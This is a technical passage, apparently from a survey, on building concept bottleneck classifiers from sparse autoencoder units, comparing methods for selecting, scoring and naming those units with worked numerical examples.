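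The average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 3.52. The SAE's only error is the missing crossing, which adds a squared error of 1 on half of the images, or 0.5 on average. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 0.5 / 3.52 = 0.86. Completeness is 1 if the task is to tell the four scenes apart, but 0 if the task is to say whether there is a crossing, because the five units have the same activations with or without one. Recovered loss would be 1 for a network whose later layers don't use the sixth axis and lower for one that relies on it.

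The redundancy scores for three pairs of units look like this:

| Pair | Cosine of dictionary vectors | Correlation of activations | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| street, lisbon | 0.96 | −0.33 | different |
| wheel (car), windscreen | 0 | 1 | different |
| wheel (car), wheel (Ferris) | 0 | −0.33 | identical |

Each measure flags a different pair as redundant. Dropping "windscreen" would not affect the scene task, since the car wheel unit fires on the same photographs, but it would lower explained variance from 0.86 to 0.57. Dropping "lisbon" would lower explained variance only to 0.84, because "street" would replace it at strength 1.92. A steep street would then differ from an ordinary one only in having a "street" strength of 1.92 instead of 2. The two "wheel" units share a name but aren't duplicates, and merging them would list a Ferris wheel as evidence for a car.

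### AnyBottle: choosing units to match a teacher

In AnyBottle, published in October 2026, Stammer and colleagues select a short list of units for one task from an SAE with 8,192 units, which was trained on general web images without reference to the task. The SAE reads image patches, and a unit's activation for an image is its highest activation on any patch. They then usually fine-tune the SAE so that the teacher gives nearly the same outputs on rebuilt activations as on the originals.

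Selection runs in rounds, adding one unit at a time.

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible from the units chosen so far. Let C be the table of their activations, with a row per image, a column per unit and an extra column of ones. Let Y be the teacher's outputs, with a column per class. Least squares gives the weights W = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀY and leaves the residual R = Y − CW.
2. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals. On each, find the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck.
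3. Shortlist up to 30 units that are strongly active on those patches, leaving out any that turn up in fewer than three images.
4. Score each shortlisted unit j by s = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ is its column of activations, and add the unit with the highest score.
5. Retrain the bottleneck's classifier and check its accuracy on held-out images. Stop when it comes within a set distance of the teacher's, when progress stalls or when no candidate scores high enough.

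In the first round there is no bottleneck to compare with the teacher, so every unit in the pool is a candidate. Without the column of ones, a unit that fires on nearly every image could score well just by matching the average of the teacher's outputs.

The score in step 4 accounts for units that fire together. Least squares leaves a residual perpendicular to the columns it has used, so a unit whose activations are proportional to those of a chosen unit scores exactly zero. In the five-unit example, "windscreen" cannot enter once the car wheel unit is in the set, and "Lisbon" enters only if the teacher treats steep streets differently from ordinary ones. The score does not depend on dictionary vectors or names. For text models, where the pool had up to 64,512 units, Stammer and colleagues added a rule that discards any candidate whose dictionary vector has a cosine above 0.6 with that of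 a chosen unit.

They tested the method on six image datasets and also ran a version that picked units at random from the same pool. In the table, the gap is the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points. Consistency is the average C² score over the set, where C² measures how similar in meaning a unit's top-activating inputs are.

| Dataset | Units, AnyBottle | Gap | Consistency | Units, random picks | Gap | Consistency |
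|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 0.44 | 185 | +0.2 | 0.27 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 | 0.34 | 129 | −1.4 | 0.28 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 0.40 | 265 | +0.4 | 0.31 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 150 | −0.9 | 0.34 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 0.27 | 231 | +1.0 | 0.24 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | 0.29 | 428 | −11.7 | 0.21 |

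AnyBottle's sets are small. On five of the six datasets, a linear classifier trained on the whole SAE used 16 to 60 times as many units, counting only those active on the test images. But on the same five datasets, randomly chosen units came about as close to the teacher as AnyBottle's sets did, though it took more of them. It is evidently not hard to match a teacher with a few hundred SAE units, however they are chosen. Careful selection gave a shorter list of individually more consistent units, which helps anyone who has to read it.

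Skin lesions were harder for AnyBottle, which finished 12.4 points behind the teacher without fine-tuning on the task and 2.2 points behind after fine-tuning. The general pool apparently lacked the concepts that dermatology needs, and selection can't add a concept that the pool doesn't contain. Fine-tuning made little difference on Dogs-10 and the mixed set of animals and machines.

The results on text were similar. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, a classifier using about 94 units reached 90.4% accuracy, the same as one using the full dictionary, which had 31,477 active units.

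The quality of the teacher matters a great deal, however. In one experiment, the teacher was a small language model prompted to say which part of a medical abstract a sentence came from. It was right only about 28% of the time, with five possible answers. Using this teacher, AnyBottle selected 23 units that gave 43.8% accuracy. A classifier on the same SAE's whole dictionary reached 70.9%, so the dictionary contained useful units that AnyBottle missed because of the poor teacher.

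A teacher can also be accurate because it relies on a shortcut. Stammer and colleagues say their method selects concepts for reducing disagreement with the teacher, not for being correct, so the bottleneck will rely on the same shortcut. They argue that a short list of concepts makes shortcuts easier to spot. One concept chosen for skin lesions is named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which describes the surroundings of a lesion. A dermatologist reading 447 names might well notice that one, but would still have to check whether the unit responds to hair.

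### PCBM-ReD: choosing phrases to rebuild the image

PCBM-ReD, from *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, January 2026), needs no teacher and aims to cover the backbone. It trains an SAE on the CLIP vectors of each task's own images, so its concepts are task-specific. For each unit, a multimodal model describes the 20 images that activate it most, and a language model turns the descriptions into ten candidate phrases. The language model then rates each phrase from 1 to 10, with instructions to favour visible features that distinguish the classes and avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds. Only phrases that score above 6 are kept.

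The next step picks a subset of phrases whose CLIP text vectors can together rebuild the image vectors. If Iᵢ is the vector of image i and the t's are the text vectors of the chosen phrases, the aim is to minimise

Σᵢ min over β of ‖Iᵢ − (β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … )‖²

Trying every subset would take far too long, so the algorithm adds one phrase at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the remaining error. It also rejects any phrase whose text vector t is an exact linear combination of those already chosen. It does this by checking whether z = tᵀ(1 − P)t is zero, where P projects onto the span of the chosen vectors.

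This guarantees independence only in a narrow sense. Two unit-length text vectors with a cosine of 0.98 leave z = 0.04, so near-synonyms pass, although they tend to come late because they reduce the error very little. The test also doesn't use the images on which concepts appear, so "yellow petals" and "dark centre" count as independent even if every flower in the dataset has both or neither.

On the eleven tasks used to test LaBo, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy, 1.3 points above LaBo and 0.4 below the plain linear classifier. In tests on three of the datasets, accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 phrases. The selection method beat random sampling and k-means clustering, most noticeably for small bottlenecks.

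The rebuilt vectors were also almost as good as the originals for zero-shot classification, at 69.7% in both cases. That is strong evidence of coverage, but it is less impressive given how many phrases each image may use. Gong and colleagues tune that number for each image, starting their search at 650. CLIP's shared space for this backbone has 768 dimensions, and 650 random directions in a space that size would on average account for about 85% of a vector's squared length. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the phrases suit the image.

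Coverage on this scale also undermines the language model's filter. If the filter removes "blurred green background" but the remaining phrases still rebuild CLIP's vector almost exactly, the background must still be in the rebuilt vector, spread over phrases about beaks and feathers. In a survey, 39 volunteers rated the explanations higher with the filter than without it. Their ratings show that the filter improves the wording, but they can't show that it removes the background shortcut from the classifier.

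### Quality scores that need no trained bottleneck

Tapli and colleagues proposed a score for judging a concept list before anyone trains a classifier on it. Their framework, CBM-Suite, appeared in March 2026. For each image, they measure how well every concept on the list matches it, using CLIP or a similar model, and rescale the matches to a common mean and spread. They keep the 100 strongest, turn them into shares p that add up to 1 with the softmax function, and compute the entropy

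H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all 100 match about equally, with a maximum of log 100, or about 4.61. The idea is that a relevant list should produce a few clear matches per image.

Tapli and colleagues tested the score by comparing suitable concepts with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". The suitable concepts were human-made attributes for CUB200's bird photographs and GPT-3's lists for ImageNet100 and Places365. SAIL, like CLIP, places images and texts in the same space.

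| Images | CLIP, suitable | CLIP, Roman law | SAIL, suitable | SAIL, Roman law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 4.479 | 4.480 | 3.660 | 4.504 |
| CUB200 | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.305 | 4.491 |
| Places365 | 4.482 | 4.472 | 3.077 | 4.505 |

The score works with SAIL. An entropy of 3.660 is what 39 equally strong concepts would give, and 4.504 is what 90 would give. With CLIP, which most CBMs of this kind use, the two lists are practically tied on ImageNet100, and the Roman law list scores slightly better on birds and scenes. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless report a clear separation across all the models. CLIP's scores did separate real words from random letters, but that is a much easier test.

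They also tried using the score to clean up a list made of three quarters bird attributes and one quarter random strings. When they removed concepts to lower the entropy, 17.9% of the removed entries were random strings, against 13.7% when they removed concepts blindly. Blind removal should give about 25%, so it is hard to conclude much from either figure.

The score has a further problem for discovered concepts. Training pushes an SAE towards a few active units per input, so its activations will tend to have low entropy whether or not the units mean anything.

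Other scores use only the words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) gave the classifier machine-written captions instead of concept scores, and they judged concept sets by purity and separation. Purity is the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vector for a class name and the average of the vectors for that class's concepts. Separation is the average cosine distance between the classes' averages. They also had GPT-3.5 judge whether each concept belonged with its class.

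On bird species, HybridCBM, an earlier method, had the highest separation (0.80, against 0.16 for the captions and 0.07 for a third method). It also had the lowest purity, and GPT-3.5 accepted 46% of its phrases, against 92% for the captions. Cagliyan and colleagues explain that HybridCBM's training pushes its concepts apart, which raises separation by construction. Purity is also easy to raise, since a list that repeated the class name would score perfectly.

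Purity and separation require a list of concepts for each class, which a shared, task-agnostic bottleneck doesn't have until someone trains a classifier on it. More importantly, neither score depends on the units. Shuffling the names among the units that serve a class would make the explanations wrong without changing either score.

C² depends on the units, but only through the inputs that activate them most. It is also an average over individual units, so ten copies of one good "dog" unit would score as well as ten equally good units for different things. The scores in the AnyBottle table come from image patches, and Stammer and colleagues warn against comparing them with scores for methods that give one activation per image.

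### What a partly random dictionary scores

All these scores would be easier to interpret if researchers knew what a bad dictionary would score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) provided two tests of this.

The first used artificial activations, so that the true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four modern types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at a time, and measured how close the nearest dictionary vector came to each true feature.

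When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which forces exactly 20 units to be active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The features could therefore be recovered from the data, and the other three types reconstructed it fairly well without doing so.

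In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Unlike real concepts, the features in this test occurred independently of one another. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best.

This matters for a bottleneck because the missing concepts are the rare ones, and leaving them out barely lowers explained variance. AnyBottle's image SAE combines BatchTopK with Matryoshka, another of the three types that did badly. The artificial test did not include the ReLU type that Rao and colleagues used.

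The second test used real activations from language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs with 73,728 units. The true features in these activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary vectors stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stayed random, which largely determined in advance what made each unit fire. In the soft-frozen version, each dictionary vector could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

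To score interpretability, one language model described each of 200 units from the text that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the unit. Fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and the best weakened ones 0.87. At detecting a concept, such as the language of a text, from a single unit, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the weakened ones 0.69. At editing one fact in the model without disturbing others, the weakened version scored slightly higher, 0.73 to 0.72.

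The strongest rival was usually the soft-frozen SAE, which is only partly random. A dictionary vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Unrelated vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines around 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the concept-detection score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

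The versions with completely random parts did worse. At the same sparsity they explained roughly 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and only about 30% of the frozen-encoder units had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across 30 comparisons between trained and deliberately weakened SAEs, the trained ones were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on concept detection in 21 and on editing in 20. Training therefore helps, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a rejection of SAEs.

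Their evidence on images is much more limited. They compared trained and untrained SAEs on four layers of a CLIP image encoder by looking at the images that activated each unit, and they give no numbers. Some trained units were clearly more coherent at two of the layers, and many were ambiguous at the other two.

Still, the results change how to read the scores for a discovered bottleneck. A dictionary can reach an explained variance of 0.7 while missing nine tenths of the features. A bottleneck may need only enough units to match its teacher well, as AnyBottle's random picks suggested. Those picks came from a trained SAE, and Stammer and colleagues did not try a frozen one, so it is unknown how much of their consistency score a near-random dictionary would reach. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on every score.

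A random dictionary can score better on redundancy than a trained one. Random vectors in a large space are almost perpendicular, so a frozen random decoder has hardly any near-parallel pairs, and AnyBottle's 0.6 filter would remove almost none of its vectors. Each vector would also have a nearest word in the vocabulary, so a naming step like Discover-then-Name's would name all of them, though almost certainly with low similarities.

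## Naming the discovered concepts

Training an SAE produces numbered units without names. To name one, a program can use the unit's dictionary vector, the images that do and don't activate it, or its response to new images that test a guessed name. Comparing vectors takes very little computing. Showing images to a multimodal language model costs about two US cents per unit. Experiments with new images take so much computing that researchers run them only on units they have already decided to keep.

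### Matching the dictionary vector to a word

Discover-then-Name uses the dictionary vector alone. Rao and colleagues ran their 20,000 English words through CLIP's text encoder, T, and gave each unit c the name

name(c) = the word v with the highest cos(p_c, T(v))

where p_c is the unit's dictionary vector. (The formula in their paper has "arg min", which would pick the worst word, but a figure caption makes clear that they mean the highest similarity.)

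The reasoning is that if c were the only active unit, the decoder would output a multiple of its dictionary vector p_c. That makes p_c the SAE's version of an image that contains only this concept. CLIP's training puts images near their captions, so the word nearest to p_c should be one that would appear in that image's caption.

Suppose the shared space has only three dimensions, which stand for bridges, hanging cables and towns. A unit for suspension bridges has the dictionary vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the vocabulary has three words.

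| Word | Text vector | Cosine with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 |
| lisbon | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.60 |
| village | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 |

All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the dot product. For "bridge" it is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.77. The unit is named "bridge", and the name omits the cables because no word on the list combines them with bridges. If the list also included "suspension bridge" with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), the unit would get that name instead, with a cosine of 0.96. If the original list lacked "bridge", the name would be "lisbon", and if the list also lacked "lisbon", the name would be "village".

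Rao and colleagues found two units that were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the units became "prague" and "lisbon". These names aren't arbitrary, since Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge. When the team added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each unit took the phrase that fitted it. Two units named "tree" changed in the same way. They became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" when more phrases were available, and "ornaments" and "branches" without "tree".

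The units were the same throughout, and so was everything a classifier would compute from them. Only the printed words changed.

A longer vocabulary helps, but it is hard to know what to add. Rao and colleagues knew to add "suspension bridge" because they had looked at the images and seen what was missing, and automatic naming is supposed to make that inspection unnecessary. Adding every two-word phrase is impractical, because 20,000 words make 400 million ordered pairs, most of them nonsense.

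The bigger problem is that the rule assigns a word to every dictionary vector, including those of dead units and of units that respond to nothing a person would recognise. If the 20,000 word vectors pointed in independent random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.13 with it. This is only a rough guide, because real word vectors are not spread out like that. But even a photograph and its own caption often have a CLIP cosine of only 0.2 to 0.3, so there is little difference between the cosine of a good match and that of the closest unrelated word.

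In their user study instructions, Rao and colleagues showed a unit named "specified" as an example of one whose images had nothing clear in common. De Santis and colleagues ran a Discover-then-Name model on a photograph of a melanoma, and the two largest contributions were "magnesium" and "ted". For a photograph of a great grey shrike, a songbird, the top five included "kramer" and "flea". These could be bad names, or reasonable names for units that fire weakly on pictures unlike the web images the SAE learned from, and the explanation doesn't show which.

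One could leave a unit unnamed if its best cosine is too low. Rao and colleagues did this when they matched units to a set of scene attributes, and their raters found names with higher cosines more accurate. In a bottleneck, however, dropping the unnamed units would lose whatever information they carry, and keeping them would leave blank entries in the explanations.

The method also names each unit from its dictionary vector, without using any images. That vector determines what the unit adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder weights determine when it fires. The name therefore can't reflect gaps in when the unit fires, such as the "dog" unit's failure to fire for poodles.

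Vocabulary matching has the advantage of needing little compute. Naming all 8,192 units takes about 164 million cosine similarities, which a graphics card can compute in seconds, and no queries to a language model.

### Matching activation patterns

An older line of work names units by their behaviour on a set of images. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compared the regions where a neuron was active with pixel-by-pixel labels in a dataset built for the purpose, so it could only find concepts that someone had labelled. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2022, replaced the labels with CLIP's scores. It runs probe images through the network and records the unit's activation on each. CLIP then scores the same images against every word in a vocabulary, and the unit gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

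Suppose there are four probe images, of a suspension bridge, a stone bridge, a skyline and a forest, and the unit's activations on them are 3, 1, 0 and 0. CLIP's scores might be 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 for "bridge", and 0.26, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 for "cable". "Bridge" has the higher score on the image that activates the unit most. But "cable" follows the pattern more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.79, so it would win. (CLIP-Dissect's usual measure is more elaborate than a correlation and gives most weight to the strongest images.)

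CLIP-Dissect needs no dictionary vector in CLIP's space, so it works on any image network, including the ordinary classifiers that Discover-then-Name can't handle. Rao and colleagues used it to name CLIP's raw neurons when they compared those with SAE units. CLIP-Dissect still picks names from a fixed list, so it always returns a word, even when none fits. Its names also depend on the probe images. If every suspension bridge in those images stands in a city, they can't show whether a unit responds to the bridge or to the city.

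### Describing example images

A multimodal language model can write a name for a concept instead of picking one. Researchers first did this in 2023 for neurons in language models, by showing one language model passages that activated a neuron in another. The naming step in De Santis and colleagues' Mechanistic CBM is a clear example for images.

For each unit, De Santis and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it, with the regions that contribute most to the activation highlighted, and ten images that don't activate it. Of the non-activating images, five were random and five were those most similar to the activating ones. GPT-4.1 then wrote a short description of what the unit responds to. They told it not to use class names and made it try again if it did, because a high "great grey shrike" score would not explain why a bird was classified as a great grey shrike.

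The similar images rule out more wrong names than the random ones do. Suppose a unit responds to a black stripe across a bird's eyes, and the ten activating images all show grey birds. Random birds from the dataset would rule out "bird", but "grey bird" would still fit. An image of a grey bird without the stripe would rule out "grey bird" too.

The names are far more specific than single words. On the shrike photograph, the concepts that contributed most in the Mechanistic CBM were "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings". The naming accounts for only part of the improvement, because the Mechanistic CBM's units also came from a network trained on bird species.

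Naming cost about two US cents and took 10 to 20 seconds per concept. At that rate, naming the 2,648 concepts in the ImageNet model costs about $53, and naming a dictionary of 8,192 units would cost about $164. Naming a whole dictionary is therefore affordable, though with a task-specific method like this one the cost recurs for each new network.

In De Santis and colleagues' skin-lesion model, some of the concepts for ordinary moles were named with terms about skin tone. They think this happened because the unit responded to the skin around the mole, the highlighting slightly changed how that skin looked, and GPT-4.1 read too much into the difference. Marking the relevant part of an image may therefore produce names that describe the marking instead of the image.

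The names also depend heavily on which model writes them. For the same SAE units, InternVL3.5, an open model, wrote more generic names than GPT-4.1, and many of them were nearly the same. Merging the near-identical names left the ImageNet model with 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648, and the skin-lesion model with 38 instead of 73.

Written names also share a weakness with vocabulary matching, because the prompt usually demands an answer. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) told their models to output exactly three concepts for every unit they named. A unit whose images have nothing in common would also get three concepts, and they would probably sound more convincing than "specified".

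### What near misses add

Bouanani and colleagues also tested how much the non-activating images help, by generating names with and without them. They paired each image that strongly activated a unit with a near miss, the image closest to it in CLIP's space among those that activated the unit less than average. They then showed a multimodal model a grid of nine activating images, either alone or next to a grid of their nine near misses. When they showed both grids, they asked the model for concepts present in every image of the first and absent from the second.

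Models gave three labels to each of the 200 most active units of an SAE. Of the 600 labels, 390 were distinct when the models saw only activating images, and 529 were distinct when they also saw near misses. The average label length rose slightly, from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. Distinct labels aren't necessarily correct, but the labels made with near misses also followed the units' activations more closely for all but one of the models tested.

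The images that activated one unit most strongly showed women in various settings, and labels based on those images alone were about what people were doing. The near misses were mostly pictures of men, and when those were included, the labels were about women instead.

The same idea works without a language model. If a is the CLIP vector of an activating image and b is the vector of its near miss, both of length 1, Bouanani and colleagues compute

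v = a − γ (a · b) b

This removes some or all of a's overlap with b, depending on γ, a number between 0 and 1. The method averages the results over many pairs, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and chooses the label whose text vector best fits the average.

For example, a unit might respond to cobwebs in a toy space whose two axes stand for webs and spiders. A typical activating image shows a large spider on its web, so a = (0.6, 0.8). Without subtraction, "spider" scores 0.8 and "web" scores 0.6, so the unit gets the wrong name. The near miss shows a spider with no web, so b = (0, 1). Subtracting with γ = 1 removes the spider part entirely and gives v = (0.6, 0), while γ = 0.5 gives v = (0.6, 0.4). "Web" scores higher than "spider" in both cases.

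Bouanani and colleagues found a unit much like this one. Nearly all its strongest images included a spider, and the methods that used only activating images named it "spider" or "garden_spider". But one of the strongest images showed a web without a spider, and subtracting the near misses changed the name to "spider_web".

The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a unit that responded to elephants, the near misses were other animals in the same kind of landscape. Subtracting them removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the unit was named "elephant_tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it was named "african_elephant". We don't yet have a principled way to choose γ in advance, and a reader who sees only the name "elephant_tree" can't tell that γ was too high.

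Skin lesions were harder still, because the images look so alike. The activating images and their near misses had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Subtracting the full shared component from one of two such vectors leaves it with about 28% of its length and removes much of the useful signal. Subtracting half as much worked better here too.

The dataset also has to contain near misses. If it has no picture of a spider without a web, no value of γ will separate the two. And a unit that responds only to cats in cartons could be named "carton", because its near misses would be cats elsewhere and subtracting them would remove "cat" from the name.

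### Testing a guess on new images

Generated images can supply the comparisons that a dataset lacks. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use them in a fairly simple way in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They first drop neurons that don't respond much more strongly to their top images than to typical ones, so unlike the methods above, their method can leave a neuron unnamed. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the region that activates it and group the crops by similarity. They give each group the two best-matching phrases from a vocabulary. They then generate pictures of each phrase with a text-to-image model and measure how often those pictures activate the neuron.

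One neuron in a small image classifier received two candidate names in this way, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the first and 98% for the second, so the first was probably wrong, even though it came from images that strongly activated the neuron. Across a larger classifier, the average rate was 86%, against 58% for names from CLIP-Dissect. Part of that gap arises because the method discards names that fail this test, and the comparison then uses the same test.

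The check catches wrong names but not names that are too narrow. If a unit responds to dogs in general, pictures of poodles would activate it, so the name "poodle" would pass. To catch this, someone has to try pictures the name doesn't cover, such as other dogs, and which ones to try depends on the name.

MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues published in 2024, is an agent that labels units using a multimodal language model to design and run its own experiments. Stammer and colleagues used an open-source version to name the units in AnyBottle. The agent can get a unit's activation on any image, with a heatmap of where in the image the unit responds, and look up the images that activate the unit most. It can also generate new images and edit existing ones. In each round it writes a short Python program to run an experiment and then reads the results. It continues until it settles on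 a label or reaches the 25th round, when it is prompted to conclude. It also gives a longer description and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The instructions tell the agent to treat a label like "dog" as a starting point and work out whether the unit depends on shape, texture, colour, one part of the object or the background. If the images that activate the unit most strongly all show dogs on grass, for instance, the agent can replace the grass with sand and check whether the unit still activates, then recolour the dog, then crop the picture to the ears. Some names in AnyBottle are this precise, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head".

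### Why the agent comes last

This is much more work per unit. Stammer and colleagues don't report a cost, but their instructions suggest generating or editing one to three images per experiment, so 25 rounds could take up to 75 images. Covering the whole dictionary of 8,192 units could take up to 614,400 images, plus the agent's reasoning. Covering only the 34 units that AnyBottle kept for Imagenette would take at most 2,550. Many runs will stop early, but the ratio between the two totals would stay about the same.

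The saving depends on choosing units before naming them. AnyBottle can do this because it compares their activations with the teacher's outputs, without using words. PCBM-ReD selects phrases instead of units, so it has to write candidates for its whole dictionary first. Even after selection, the agent may have several hundred units to name, as with the 447 for skin lesions.

The drawback of this approach is that tasks no longer share names. AnyBottle usually fine-tunes its SAE for each dataset, which can change what a unit responds to, so a name the agent gave a unit for one task may not fit it in the next. Discover-then-Name assigns less reliable names, but only has to do so once.

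The agent's names aren't as well tested as the description of MAIA suggests. Its instructions allow it to answer without running any experiments if the example images seem decisive. In this set-up, the agent was also a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, and the example images didn't fit into its reasoning prompt. It started from a written summary of the top four images instead, so a mistake in the summary could affect every later experiment.

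Experiments also depend on what an image generator can produce. Bouanani and colleagues skipped their generated-image tests on skin lesions because no suitable generator was available. General-purpose generators are probably least reliable on specialised images like these, where names are also hardest to check by eye.

Stammer and colleagues report one probable naming mistake in their own Imagenette bottleneck. The agent named a unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it most seem to show the handle and trigger of a chainsaw. Imagenette has classes for both gas pumps and chainsaws. If "fuel nozzle" appeared among the reasons for predicting "chain saw", a reader would suspect that the classifier had learned a strange association, when the name is more likely to be wrong.

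## Testing whether a name fits its unit

Stammer and colleagues found the doubtful "fuel nozzle" label by looking at the unit's images. That works for a few units, but a bottleneck can have thousands, and two people can disagree about the same images. Quantitative tests start from the requirement that someone who knows only a unit's name should be able to predict which images activate it and which do not.

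Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that almost all published methods for scoring names compare two lists, each with an entry for every image. One list holds the unit's activations. The other records whether the named concept is present, according to human raters, existing labels or another model. The methods differ in which images they include and how they compare the lists, and those choices determine which wrong names score well.

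### Precision and recall of a name

The simplest comparison treats the unit as either active or silent and counts images.

recall = (images where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (images where the unit is active)

precision = (images where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (images where the concept is present)

Recall is low when the unit fires on things the name leaves out. Precision is low when the unit stays silent on things the name covers. (Some researchers use the two terms the other way round, because they think of the unit as a detector of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as a predictor of the unit.)

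Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and a made-up unit with the name "striped" behaves like this:

| Images | Unit active | Unit silent |
|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 100 | 0 |
| Other striped things, such as tigers, shirts and flags | 20 | 880 |
| Nothing striped | 5 | 8,995 |

The unit is active on 125 images, and 120 of them show something striped, so the name "striped" has a recall of 120/125 = 0.96. But the set has 1,000 images of striped things and the unit is active on only 120 of them, so the name's precision is 0.12. The name "zebra" has a recall of 100/125 = 0.80 and a precision of 1.

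The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. It is 0.21 for "striped" and 0.89 for "zebra". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. It is 0.12 for "striped" and 0.80 for "zebra".

Readers of a CBM's explanations are much more likely to notice a name's low recall than its low precision. When a unit fires on something its name leaves out, the explanation includes a word that doesn't fit the picture, such as "gentoo" for a bee eater. When a unit doesn't fire on something its name covers, it contributes zero and doesn't appear in the explanation. A reader who sees no "striped" entry for a photograph of a tiger might conclude that the classifier doesn't use the stripes, though it may well use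 them through a unit with another name.

Both numbers also depend on the test set. If zebras are the only striped things in a set of safari photographs, the names "striped" and "zebra" would get identical scores. In a task-agnostic bottleneck, a name that fits its unit on web images may therefore not fit it on the images of a new task.

### What the original evidence covers

The best-known illustration of Discover-then-Name shows units with names such as "turquoise", "sunglasses", "fog", "asleep" and "striped", each with the images that activate it most in four datasets. The images fit the names well, and those for "asleep" show sleeping animals of several species. But Rao and colleagues chose these units because their dictionary vectors had a high cosine similarity with their names, so the illustration shows the method where it should work best.

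Their user study sampled more evenly. They sorted the 8,192 units by that cosine similarity, which they call alignment, and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. As a baseline, they drew nine of the 1,024 raw neurons in CLIP's output, three from each of three similar groups, and named them with CLIP-Dissect. For each of these 24 units and neurons, participants saw the name and a grid of twelve images, the four that activated it most strongly from each of ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it.

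Participants found the SAE units clearly more consistent than the neurons. Among both SAE units and neurons, those with lower alignment were less consistent and had less accurate names, so a low cosine can be used to flag doubtful names without extra work.

Only 22 people responded to the survey, which Rao and colleagues circulated internally, and they rated 15 of 8,192 units. Each rated unit from the middle group represents about 840 units in the dictionary and each from the outer groups represents 400, so an unweighted average over the 15 would not describe the whole dictionary. The comparison of SAE unit names with neuron names is also hard to interpret, because both the type of unit and the naming method differed.

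The grids showed only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so the ratings measure something close to recall at the top of the activation range. For the made-up "striped" unit, participants would probably see twelve zebras, agree that they are all striped, and rate the name highly.

Rao and colleagues also tested their units against existing labels in SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs labeled for 102 attributes. They renamed the units using only those attributes, and dropped units that never activated or lay far from every attribute. They merged units that shared an attribute by taking the highest activation among them, and used held-out images to choose a threshold above which each attribute counted as present.

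For each photograph, they then computed the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes that are both predicted and present by the number that are predicted, present or both. If a photograph has ten attributes and the model predicts ten, three of them correct, the index is 3/17, or about 18%. The units averaged 18.3%. CLIP averaged 22.0% without the SAE, when the team compared each photograph directly with the text of each attribute. An earlier CBM method scored 15.7% in a similar setting.

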